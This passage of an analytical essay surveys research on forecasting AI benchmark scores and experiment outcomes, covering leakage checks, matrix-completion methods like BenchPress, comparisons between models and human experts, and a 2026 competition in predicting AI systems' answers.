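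The researchers took 2,290 scores from published papers. They worried most about leakage, because a model that had read a paper could recall the result. They checked 60 of the descriptions by hand and found one that revealed which test it described and none that revealed the score. About two thirds of the scores came from 2025 papers, published after the forecasting model's training cutoff. In one experiment the models could also search the literature, with the source papers blocked. The researchers had first tried GPT-5's own web search, but it made about 70% of the source papers identifiable.

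The table gives each forecaster's mean absolute error in points. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two statistical methods learned from numerical summaries of the other descriptions and their scores.

| Forecaster | 2023–2024 papers | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average score | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (statistical) | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| XGBoost (statistical) | 20.3 | 21.4 |
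| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.5 | 21.4 |

GPT-5 removed 36% of the baseline's error on the 2025 papers. The baseline is demanding because it uses the average of the scores being predicted, which no forecaster could know in advance. GPT-5 was almost as accurate on papers published after its cutoff as on earlier ones, so its accuracy probably did not come mainly from memory. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search, compared with 25.5 for the average. They also asked GPT-5 with search to forecast the outcome of their own study. It predicted an average error of 16.0 points, and the actual error was 14.7.

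An error of 15 points is still large. If a model's true score is 60%, forecasts of 45% and 75% are both about typical. GPT-5 was more useful for judging which of two tests is harder. When it compared different parts of the same dataset, with the same model, prompt and scoring method, it put them in the right order much more often than chance, especially when the actual scores were far apart. Qwen3's average error was only four to five points larger than GPT-5's, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points lower.

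Predicting which of two scores will be higher is probably easier than predicting the scores themselves, because anything a forecaster misjudges about the whole dataset affects both predictions and cancels out when they are compared. In one example using word puzzles from a radio programme, GPT-4o solved 65% of the puzzles that callers answer live on air and 6% of those that listeners have a week to think about. The predictions were 68% and 14%, both too high but in the right order and with nearly the right gap.

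The forecasts also responded sensibly to the number of answer options. When the researchers rewrote 50 descriptions to offer more options, from 2 up to 20, the predicted score fell in every case, by 15.6 points on average. They did not test whether real scores would fall as far. About a third of the 100 largest errors came from predicting scores too close to what random guessing would earn, and another third from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps.

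Seven PhD students in the field tried the same task, each making 20 predictions and spending two or three minutes on each one. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for a baseline that always guesses the average score on those items, and GPT-5 did better than the students. The pilot is too small to rank the students. If the size of one person's errors has a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 20 predictions will vary by more than three points by chance, which is more than the students' 2.1-point advantage over the baseline.

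All the scores in the study belonged to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose abilities people had documented extensively before GPT-5 was trained. GPT-5 therefore mainly had to estimate how difficult the test was. Models are less reliable at predicting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, even after repeated failures. Some, especially Anthropic's Claude models, became much less overconfident with experience. Models that were better at the tasks were generally no better at predicting which ones they would solve.

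### Filling in missing scores from known ones

Forecasters can predict a system's score far more accurately if they have seen its results on other benchmarks. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated because the tests draw on overlapping abilities, and because more computing power, better data and better training methods tend to improve a model at nearly everything.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) measured how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible combinations. Within groups of models that had all taken the same tests, one factor explained between 78% and 90% of the variation, and two factors explained between 91% and 98%. The first factor is general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it. The second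 separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from models that are relatively better at contest mathematics and searching the web.

Some of these percentages come from very small groups of models. Only six models had taken the same 13 tests, and five factors are always enough to describe the differences between six models. The full collection also ranges from tiny models to the largest available, which makes general capability look more important than it would among the leading systems alone. Two factors gave the lowest error when the researchers hid some scores and tried to recover them, which is stronger evidence for using two.

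Their method, BenchPress, first converts percentages to log-odds and rescales each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

μ + a_m + c_b + u_m · v_b.

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is how far the model's known scores lie above or below that average, and c_b is the same for the benchmark. To correct for a model's particular strengths, the last term multiplies each of two numbers describing the model by the matching number for the benchmark, then adds the two products. The program finds these numbers by holding the benchmarks' values fixed while it solves for the models' values, then doing the reverse, and repeating until the fit to the known scores stops improving. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise. The program then converts the prediction back to a percentage.

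Suppose that models' log-odds on a coding test average 0 (a score of 50%) with a standard deviation of 1. A model that is usually one standard deviation above average should have log-odds of 1, or a score of 73%. If its other results show that it is relatively strong at coding, and this adds 0.3 to its log-odds, the predicted score rises to 79%.

The researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time.

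This 4.6 is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 14.8 in the study by Park and colleagues, because the 4.6 is a median and the 14.8 is a mean, which a few large misses raise more. If GPT-5's errors followed a bell curve, their median would be about 12.5, so most of the gap would remain. One would expect this, since GPT-5 had only a description, while the other forecaster had the model's other scores.

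Predicting a newly released model's scores is a harder test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, using only data on models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. However, these medians include the known scores as predictions with zero error. An average model in the collection has 31 scores, so when ten are known, the median is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the typical miss on a score that BenchPress had to predict would be around six points with five known scores and around five points with ten, so most of the apparent gain from the extra five comes from counting known scores as predictions.

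### What happens when the names are hidden

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave the task to GPT-5.5. For each hidden score, they showed it how five similar models had scored on the same benchmark. They tested it both with and without the real names of the models and benchmarks.

| Predictor | Names | Median error, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Shown | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 |

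Seeing the names reduced GPT-5.5's error by about a quarter. Some of that could be real insight, such as knowing that a benchmark rewards long reasoning and that the model being scored was built for it. Some could be memory, because all the scores were public and GPT-5.5 may have read many of them. The experiment can't separate the two, but repeating it with scores published after GPT-5.5's training cutoff could. Park and colleagues' results suggest that some of the advantage would remain.

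GPT-5.5 and BenchPress predicted scores about equally well when the names were hidden, although BenchPress learned from the whole table and GPT-5.5 saw only five examples. BenchPress is much cheaper because it predicts all the missing scores at once.

Researchers have since worked on tables with even more gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses models' recorded answers to individual questions as well as their scores. In one of its collections, 59% of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general-purpose table-completion model to benchmark scores, including the BenchPress data, without retraining it for each table.

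### How much room is left for skill

Once a system has a dozen published scores, forecasters have little room to differ in how accurately they predict the next one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried dozens of combinations of methods, and the best fifteen had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points. The scores themselves are not much more precise, since rerunning the same test can shift a result by one to three points and using different testing software can shift it by more than five. Even a forecaster who knew a model's ability perfectly would often miss by a few points.

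Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Suppose one forecaster's true average error is half a point lower than another's, and the difference between their errors on a single question has a standard deviation of five points. An organiser would need about 400 independent questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. A yearly survey can't ask that many, but a competition can if forecasters predict systems' answers to individual questions.

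Forecasters have more room to improve on statistical methods where those methods are inaccurate. BenchPress's errors are about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable, and it does badly on models unlike any others in the table. It can estimate in advance which of its predictions are reliable, and the fifth it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. An organiser could leave those out and test people on the rest, where knowing how a developer trained a model might help.

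BenchPress also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no system has been tested on. Forecasters then have to work from a description, and their accuracy clearly differs. GPT-5's average error on the 2025 papers was 4.8 points lower than Qwen3's, and with 1,523 predictions, luck could hardly account for more than about one point of that difference.

Questions about future top scores involve systems that don't exist yet and so have no known scores. The main unknown is such a system's general capability, which affects almost every benchmark. If one factor explains 78% of the variation across seven equally variable benchmarks, as it did in one of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's groups, the average correlation between them is about 0.74. If forecasters' errors were that correlated across questions, any number of questions would give less information than one and a half independent ones. The correlation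 between errors is probably lower, since forecasters already know roughly how capable the next systems will be, whereas the scores in the table came from models of very different strength.

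## Predicting which machine-learning experiments will work

AI researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Training one model can take days, and many promising changes don't help. Someone who could predict which of two methods will score higher would save much of that time. These predictions are also well suited to studying forecasting skill. Published papers already contain thousands of such comparisons, and the overall pace of AI progress has little effect on which method wins, whereas it affects every forecast of next year's top scores.

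### Pairs of research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from papers at the main AI conferences. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering harmful requests. The forecaster has to say which idea won on more of the benchmarks used to compare them. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They paired ideas only from the same paper, because different papers may test under different conditions. A language model extracted the ideas and results, and students then checked the test questions against the papers. The share of wrong answers they found fell from 11% in the first round of checks to 2.5% in the fourth. The final dataset has 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older pairs for training.

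The researchers built their forecasting system by fine-tuning (further training) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes. They also connected it to a search program that finds and summarises related papers. The search helped only when the summaries covered whole papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no search, 38.8% with abstracts only and 53.0% with summaries of the full text.

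For comparison, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, with five for each of five topics, such as reasoning or handling long documents. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. Each person received $50 to judge the 6 to 12 pairs on their topic and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The group's answer for each pair was the majority view of its five experts.

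| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority of five | 45 | 48.9% |
| Experts, best person on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system with search | 45 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, not fine-tuned | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned system with search | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models without fine-tuning did no better than random guessing, but they graded models more strictly than people. They asked a model each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, not 50%, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability before fine-tuning. If it gave the same answer in both orders on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those, and counting the other pairs as coin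 tosses would raise its overall score to 62%. Part of the improvement to 77% could then come from more consistent answers rather than better judgment.

### Checks for leakage and surface cues

To prevent leakage, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's official training cutoff, and limited the search program to papers from before that date.

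The 33 unpublished pairs were a stricter check because none of the ideas had appeared online. They came from a project in which researchers spent an average of about 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Each pair also compared a new idea with an established method, so if one side usually won, always choosing that side might have done just as well.

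A system could also score well by learning what winning ideas usually look like. For example, always choosing the newer idea might work, because papers tend to report that their own method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea's description made little difference, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

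The researchers then had a language model suggest other features the system might rely on, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. For 34 features, including how complex or specialised an idea was, the second figure was below 62%. Some gap was inevitable because the features came from comparing ideas the system preferred with ideas it didn't. The system probably does use such cues, but it was usually right even when they favoured the losing idea. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose only from 45.0% to 53.7% after the same training, which suggests that the data contain no very easy shortcut.

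### Whether the experts had any skill

The experts' majority view was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about what guessing would produce, but with so few pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The system got seven more pairs right. If its mistakes were unrelated to the experts', two equally good forecasters would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard, since the system scored 64% on them and 77% on the full test set.

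The result is still evidence against the experts being generally good at this task. If each had been right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five would have been right 68% of the time and would almost never have scored as low as 22. If each had been right 55% of the time, the majority would have been right 59% of the time and would have scored 22 or less about one time in ten. The result is therefore compatible with slight skill, but not with considerable skill across the whole group.

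The 60.0% for the best person on each topic does not show that some experts had skill, because Wen and colleagues chose these five people by their scores on the same questions. If five people each answered nine questions by tossing a coin, the best of them would get 69% right on average. The experts' answers overlapped a little, which lowers that figure, but luck could easily account for 60%.

The experts had few opinions in common, whether right or wrong. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But each person's own answer counts towards the majority, so five people answering by coin toss would agree with it 69% of the time.

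Nine questions per person are far too few to identify the one or two experts who might have been good. If the experts' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a ranking based on nine questions would have a reliability of about 0.08. Raising that to 0.5 would take about 100 questions per person, or 15 hours of work at the experts' pace.

### Larger tests with language models

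*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better of two machine-learning programs without running them. Across 18,438 comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Neither model had extra training for the task, so some ability to judge experiments comes from general training.

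Differences between leading models can be small. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 pairs of programs written by an AI research agent. Their accuracies ranged from 64.7% to 67.4%, a gap that could be luck even with that many pairs. Taking the majority answer gave 68.0%, and having a language model read all three models' reasoning before deciding gave 69.4%.

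A researcher choosing between two programs would have gained much more from a five-minute test than from finding the best of the three forecasters or pooling all three. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the forecasting model could spend five minutes running cut-down versions of the programs, and to 84.0% when it had four hours.

### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an experiment's new score. This tests whether a forecaster can distinguish a large improvement from a negligible one, which choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show. Most of the researchers work at Autolab AI, a company that studies automated research.

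The researchers chose eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares in New York and detecting abusive comments. For each task, the researchers began with a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to this program, carried them out, and then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs. That made 12 changes per model on each task, or 288 in total. The researchers excluded 19 because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, which left 269.

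Half of the requests were for ideas that would worsen the score but still look like reasonable proposals. This spread the outcomes more evenly between gains and losses. The five forecasting models received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes, but not which request the idea had come from.

Bansal and colleagues divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task, because a change of 0.01 means something different for taxi fares in dollars than for a score between 0 and 1. They then plotted each model's predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line.

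Two numbers, R² and a slope, describe the result. R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if all the points lie on a sloping line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. A model can have a high R² even if all its predictions are half the right size, because R² measures only how well the model separates better ideas from worse ones. The slope describes the size of the predictions. With a slope of 0.5, if one idea actually gained 2σ more than another, its predicted gain was on average only 1σ higher.

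| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Share of best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column converts R² into practical value. Suppose a researcher has many ideas and can run only the one that a model ranks highest. √R² is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so if both follow bell curves, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations (σ) above average will have an outcome √R² × z standard deviations above average, on average. The top-ranked idea's expected gain over the average idea is therefore √R² times the best idea's. With ten ideas, the best is typically 1.54σ above average. Running Opus 5.5's first choice would gain about 1.08σ and Kimi K3's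 about 0.55σ, so using the better forecaster nearly doubles the gain.

With 269 ideas, chance typically moves √R² by 0.03 to 0.05, so it can't explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.36. The order of the top three models is less certain. Opus 5.5 also beat Kimi K3 on all eight tasks, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two were equally good. These results are much clearer evidence of a difference in skill than any yearly survey of benchmark scores has produced for individual people.

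The models differed less in predicting whether a change would help or hurt. Kimi K3 was right 69% of the time, only 13 points behind Opus 5.5. But about 57% of the ideas failed to improve the score, so always predicting a worse result would have been right nearly 57% of the time. Many score changes were also so small that their direction may have depended on how the data happened to be split for training and testing. All five models did better when Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than 0.25σ.

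### Whether the models underestimate large changes

Every slope in the table is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When an idea raised the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a gain of about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ.

But any forecaster with incomplete information should show this pattern, because part of what makes a result exceptional is unpredictable. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, so that ideas predicted to gain 1σ do gain 1σ on average, the slope equals R². All five models had slopes above their R², which means their predictions were too extreme for how well they correlated with the results.

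Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each unit of predicted change, which is 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. A researcher who reads a prediction of +1σ from Kimi K3 should therefore expect a gain of about 0.6σ, and should not increase the prediction to correct for underestimation. Like many of the people in the earlier surveys, the models were overconfident, and the weakest model was the most overconfident.

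### How the ranking changes with the task

Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but 0.39 on recognising dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task using tabular numerical data to 0.02 on identifying leaves. A research group that tested forecasters on one kind of problem could therefore choose the wrong forecaster for another kind.

Some of this variation is noise, because each task had only about 34 ideas and a single large change can dominate the result. One task was to predict which people asking strangers online for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that recorded whether the giver of the pizza was known. This column presumably revealed many of the answers, since only a successful request has a giver. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, whereas Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54σ. That idea accounts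 for roughly a fifth of the variation in outcomes on the task.

Opus 5.5 could also be badly wrong. On the dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model simple, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ. Kimi K3's error was smaller because it predicted almost no change.

Longer reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Even at their lowest settings, the top three were more accurate than the other two at their highest, so reasoning length explains only part of the gap. Seeing the code changes also helped the top three, while a description of the data and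 its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5.

Bansal and colleagues checked whether models favour their own ideas. Compared with the other forecasters, models overrated their own ideas by only 0.01σ on average. They also checked whether the result depends on which model writes the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 both implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

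The researchers ran each idea in the main experiment only once, so nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster could have done. If a fifth of the variation in outcomes came from random differences between training runs, the highest possible R² would be 0.8, and Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would be closer to the limit than it appears. The study provides strong evidence that AI models differ in skill at this task, but it had no human forecasters, so it provides no evidence about whether people do.

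### Forecasts from the start of a training run

Researchers often stop a training run if its early results look unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with each run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the run. The team compared each forecast with the "no change" baseline, which repeats the last observed value.

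On smooth curves of a model's falling training error, the best language model's forecasts had 66% less error than the baseline's. A statistical method that saw only the curve had 62% less, so knowing about the experiment added little. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the best language model's forecasts had 43% less error than the baseline's, and those of the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had 13% less.

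In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues asked nine models to match two settings to the two curves they had produced. Three models did no better than chance, while the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time. On this task, too, models clearly differ in knowledge and not only in luck. But none could reliably predict which runs would fail. Training on past results helped, as in the study of research ideas. A small model trained on public training records forecast the smooth curves as well as the best large model.

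### Choosing experiments well

A forecaster can predict results accurately without having good ideas. In the Autolab study, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally good at predicting the direction of a change. But when asked for ideas that would improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. Success rates are an incomplete measure of good ideas, since a cautious model could succeed often by proposing only small, safe improvements.

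*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI models choose a series of experiments. The benchmark has eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting the text on which to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI model writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The person or model being tested then chooses the next experiment. The same AI model does the coding for everybody, which keeps programming ability from affecting the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an advanced Nvidia chip.

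The "compute multiplier" measures how quickly an attempt reaches a given score. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average these multipliers over all attempts and tasks.

The 24 recruited experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field before they began, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt set the baseline multiplier of 1, so an average expert would score below 1.

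Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in the experts' results, but they show only the middle part of the range, not individual scores. Even individual scores could not separate skill from luck, because each expert made only one attempt, whereas the models had six at each task. One expert may have done better than another on the same task through better judgment or because an early experiment happened to work. Telling these apart would require each expert to attempt several tasks.

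Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier was 1.72 for Fable 5.1, 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.59 for GLM-5.3 and 0.45 for Kimi K3. Bansal and colleagues ranked the same five models in the same order for predicting results. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match once in 120 times. The most likely explanation is that generally stronger models are better at both tasks, so the match doesn't show that they choose well because they predict well.

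The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so only Opus 5.5 clearly beat the best experts. It reached their scores much sooner but finished only slightly higher, with a final improvement 1.14 times theirs. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly salary. Eight tasks are a small sample, and a model's multiplier could differ enormously between tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asking for the next score. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Always predicting the attempt's last score gave an error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gave 0.561. The researchers also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that random variation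 would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.211. According to the trend across models, the newest ones had closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which corresponds to an error of around 0.41.

Models have improved much more slowly at predicting the results of experiments than at choosing which experiments to run. Their prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend they would not close 90% of the gap until 2030. The compute multiplier for choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the two measures have different scales, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A model that can beat experts at running a research project still makes large errors when predicting the result of its next experiment.

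A researcher who is poor at predicting which ideas will work can make up for it by learning from results. The experts whose attempts set the standard proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest experts also repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

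Prediction still helps. Foster and colleagues had an AI research agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and run only the one that a language model judged most promising. This cut the time the agent needed to reach the same score from 24 hours to about 15. Across their attempts, the quality of these choices correlated with the final score at 0.55.

The human experts in the study by Wen and colleagues had nine minutes per question and never learned from the results, while those in TasteVal typically worked for 67 hours and saw the outcome of each experiment before choosing the next. The first group's near-random predictions are therefore compatible with the second group's good research. Neither study tested the same people on both tasks, so the data can't show whether the people who choose the best experiments are also the best at predicting their results.

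## A competition in predicting AI systems' answers, at NeurIPS 2026

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which Stanford's AI Measurement Science laboratory (AIMS) ran from September to November 2026, used records of how AI systems answered individual test questions. Researchers have such records for hundreds of systems and millions of questions, whereas a yearly survey can ask only a few questions about benchmarks. Teams of up to six people submitted programs instead of their own forecasts, so differences between entries reflect the methods they chose rather than their judgment on individual questions.

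### Rules and scoring

A case in the competition is one AI system on one benchmark. AIMS counts the same model as separate systems if it runs inside different software or with a different reasoning setting. Each competing program receives the system's name, developer, release date and settings, along with the text of a question, and estimates the probability that the system answered it correctly. The questions are not in the public training data, which come from AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of 92 million recorded responses to 270 benchmarks. Programs may query commercial language models but may not search the web.

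AIMS divides the questions in each case into two halves. The program can uncover up to 31 of the system's answers from the first half, each marked right or wrong. AIMS then scores its predictions on the second half, after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 uncovered answers. If Bₙ is the Brier score after n answers, the competition score is

0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁.

The number of answers roughly doubles at each step, so the six points are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. The weighted total is the average height of the line that joins the scores at these points. Suppose a program's Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and finally 0.09. The first and last scores contribute 0.022 and 0.009, and the middle four contribute 0.2 × 0.545 = 0.109, for a total of 0.140. Half the weight falls on the predictions made after 0, 1 and 3 answers, so a program that predicts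 well from little evidence has a large advantage.

Every team that submits an entry to AIMS becomes a co-author of the published retrospective, and the top teams present their methods at a workshop. The ten best teams must release their code under an open licence to appear in the final ranking. The organisers planned to freeze that ranking on 1 December and then check the leading entries by hand. They have not yet published the final standings, so the spread between teams is unknown. But two teams have described their entries in detail, and their experiments show where programs can differ.

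A program that always says 50% scores 0.25, and the room for improvement is limited. If a system gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right, a program that says 80% every time scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. To do better, the program has to know which questions are harder. If the system has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 65% chance on the rest, a program that knew this would score 0.1375. In this example, knowing the system's overall accuracy improves the score four times as much as then knowing which questions are hard.

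### Starting from public results

A simple way to estimate a system's accuracy is to start from a guess and move towards the share of answers it has got right. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry that does only this. If the starting guess is m and the system has got s of n answers right, the program predicts

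(2m + s) / (2 + n)

for every remaining question. The guess therefore counts as much as two answers. With a guess of 0.507 and two correct answers out of three, the prediction is 0.60. After 31 answers, the guess has only 6% of the weight.

The team calculated its guesses from 17.7 million public responses. For each of 301 models, it guessed the model's average success rate, weighting every benchmark equally. For all other models, it guessed 0.507, the average across the whole collection. The program is under eight kilobytes and takes about 13 microseconds per prediction.

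To test how much the guess mattered, Ergun and colleagues replayed 79 public cases, each with eight random selections of uncovered answers. They changed only the guess. When they calculated guesses from public results, they left out the benchmark in question and closely related ones.

| Starting guess | Competition score | Brier score after 31 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2420 | 0.1751 |
| 25% | 0.2173 | 0.1746 |
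| 50% | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |
| 75% | 0.2111 | 0.1742 |
| 90% | 0.2320 | 0.1744 |
| From public results | 0.2002 | 0.1742 |

The guesses from public results did no better than saying 50%. A bad guess worsened the score at first but had almost no effect by the end. With this rule, the gap between two guesses shrinks to 2/(2 + n) of its original size after n answers. After seven answers, 22% of the gap remains. The Brier score squares errors, and the squared gap is only about 5% of its original size.

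The weight on the guess also affected the score, which worsened from 0.200 to 0.229 when the guess counted as much as 32 answers instead of two. The team had used the same public cases to develop the program, so it may have picked a weight that suits those cases unusually well.

The large amount of data about a model's record did not help, partly because 46 of the 79 cases used the general average, as the model had too few other results. But Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, found much the same with different cases. Using a system's average on other benchmarks to predict its accuracy on a new one typically gave an error of 20 percentage points, about the same as guessing 50%. A strong system can score 95% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one, so its record is of little use without information about how hard the new benchmark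 is. When Shan and colleagues added other systems' results on the same benchmark, the typical error fell to 14 points. The methods for filling in missing scores also need such results, but nobody has them before the first answer on a hidden benchmark.

### Asking a language model about the system

Shan and colleagues got their starting estimate from Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it the system's name, a few public facts about the system and up to eight sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. The prompt also included eight examples from public benchmarks, each with a system's measured accuracy, to show Claude what typical scores look like.

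The program first moves Claude's estimate q a quarter of the way towards one half, which gives

m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5).

It then combines m with the uncovered answers, counting it as four of them:

(s + 4m) / (n + 4).

If Claude estimates 0.8, m is 0.725. After two correct answers out of three, the prediction is (2 + 2.9)/7 = 0.70. Using the statistical entry's average guess instead gives 0.60. The full program also adjusts its predictions using other systems' answers, the answers to similar questions, and Claude's ratings of each question's difficulty.

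Shan and colleagues measured the estimate's value by asking how many graded answers would produce an equally accurate one. They calculated the comparison estimate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), the rule from the statistical entry with a starting guess of 50%. They tested 277 cases from competition benchmarks, most of which they had used in development, and 400 cases from benchmarks they downloaded after their final submission.

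| Cases | Typical error of a 50% guess | Typical error of Claude's estimate | Worth in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 competition cases | 20 points | 17 points | 4 |
| 400 new cases | 25 points | 13 points | 8 |

The figure of four answers is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. The difference between the two sets is also larger in squared error than in the figures of four and eight. Claude's estimate had about 27% less squared error than the 50% guess on the first set and about 73% less on the second. Systems in the second set had accuracies further from 50%, so knowing those accuracies could reduce the error more.

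Shan and colleagues also found that Claude's estimates explain 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems on seven benchmarks, each with at least 25 systems. They calculate this share as

K = 1 − Var(e) / (r · Var(a)),

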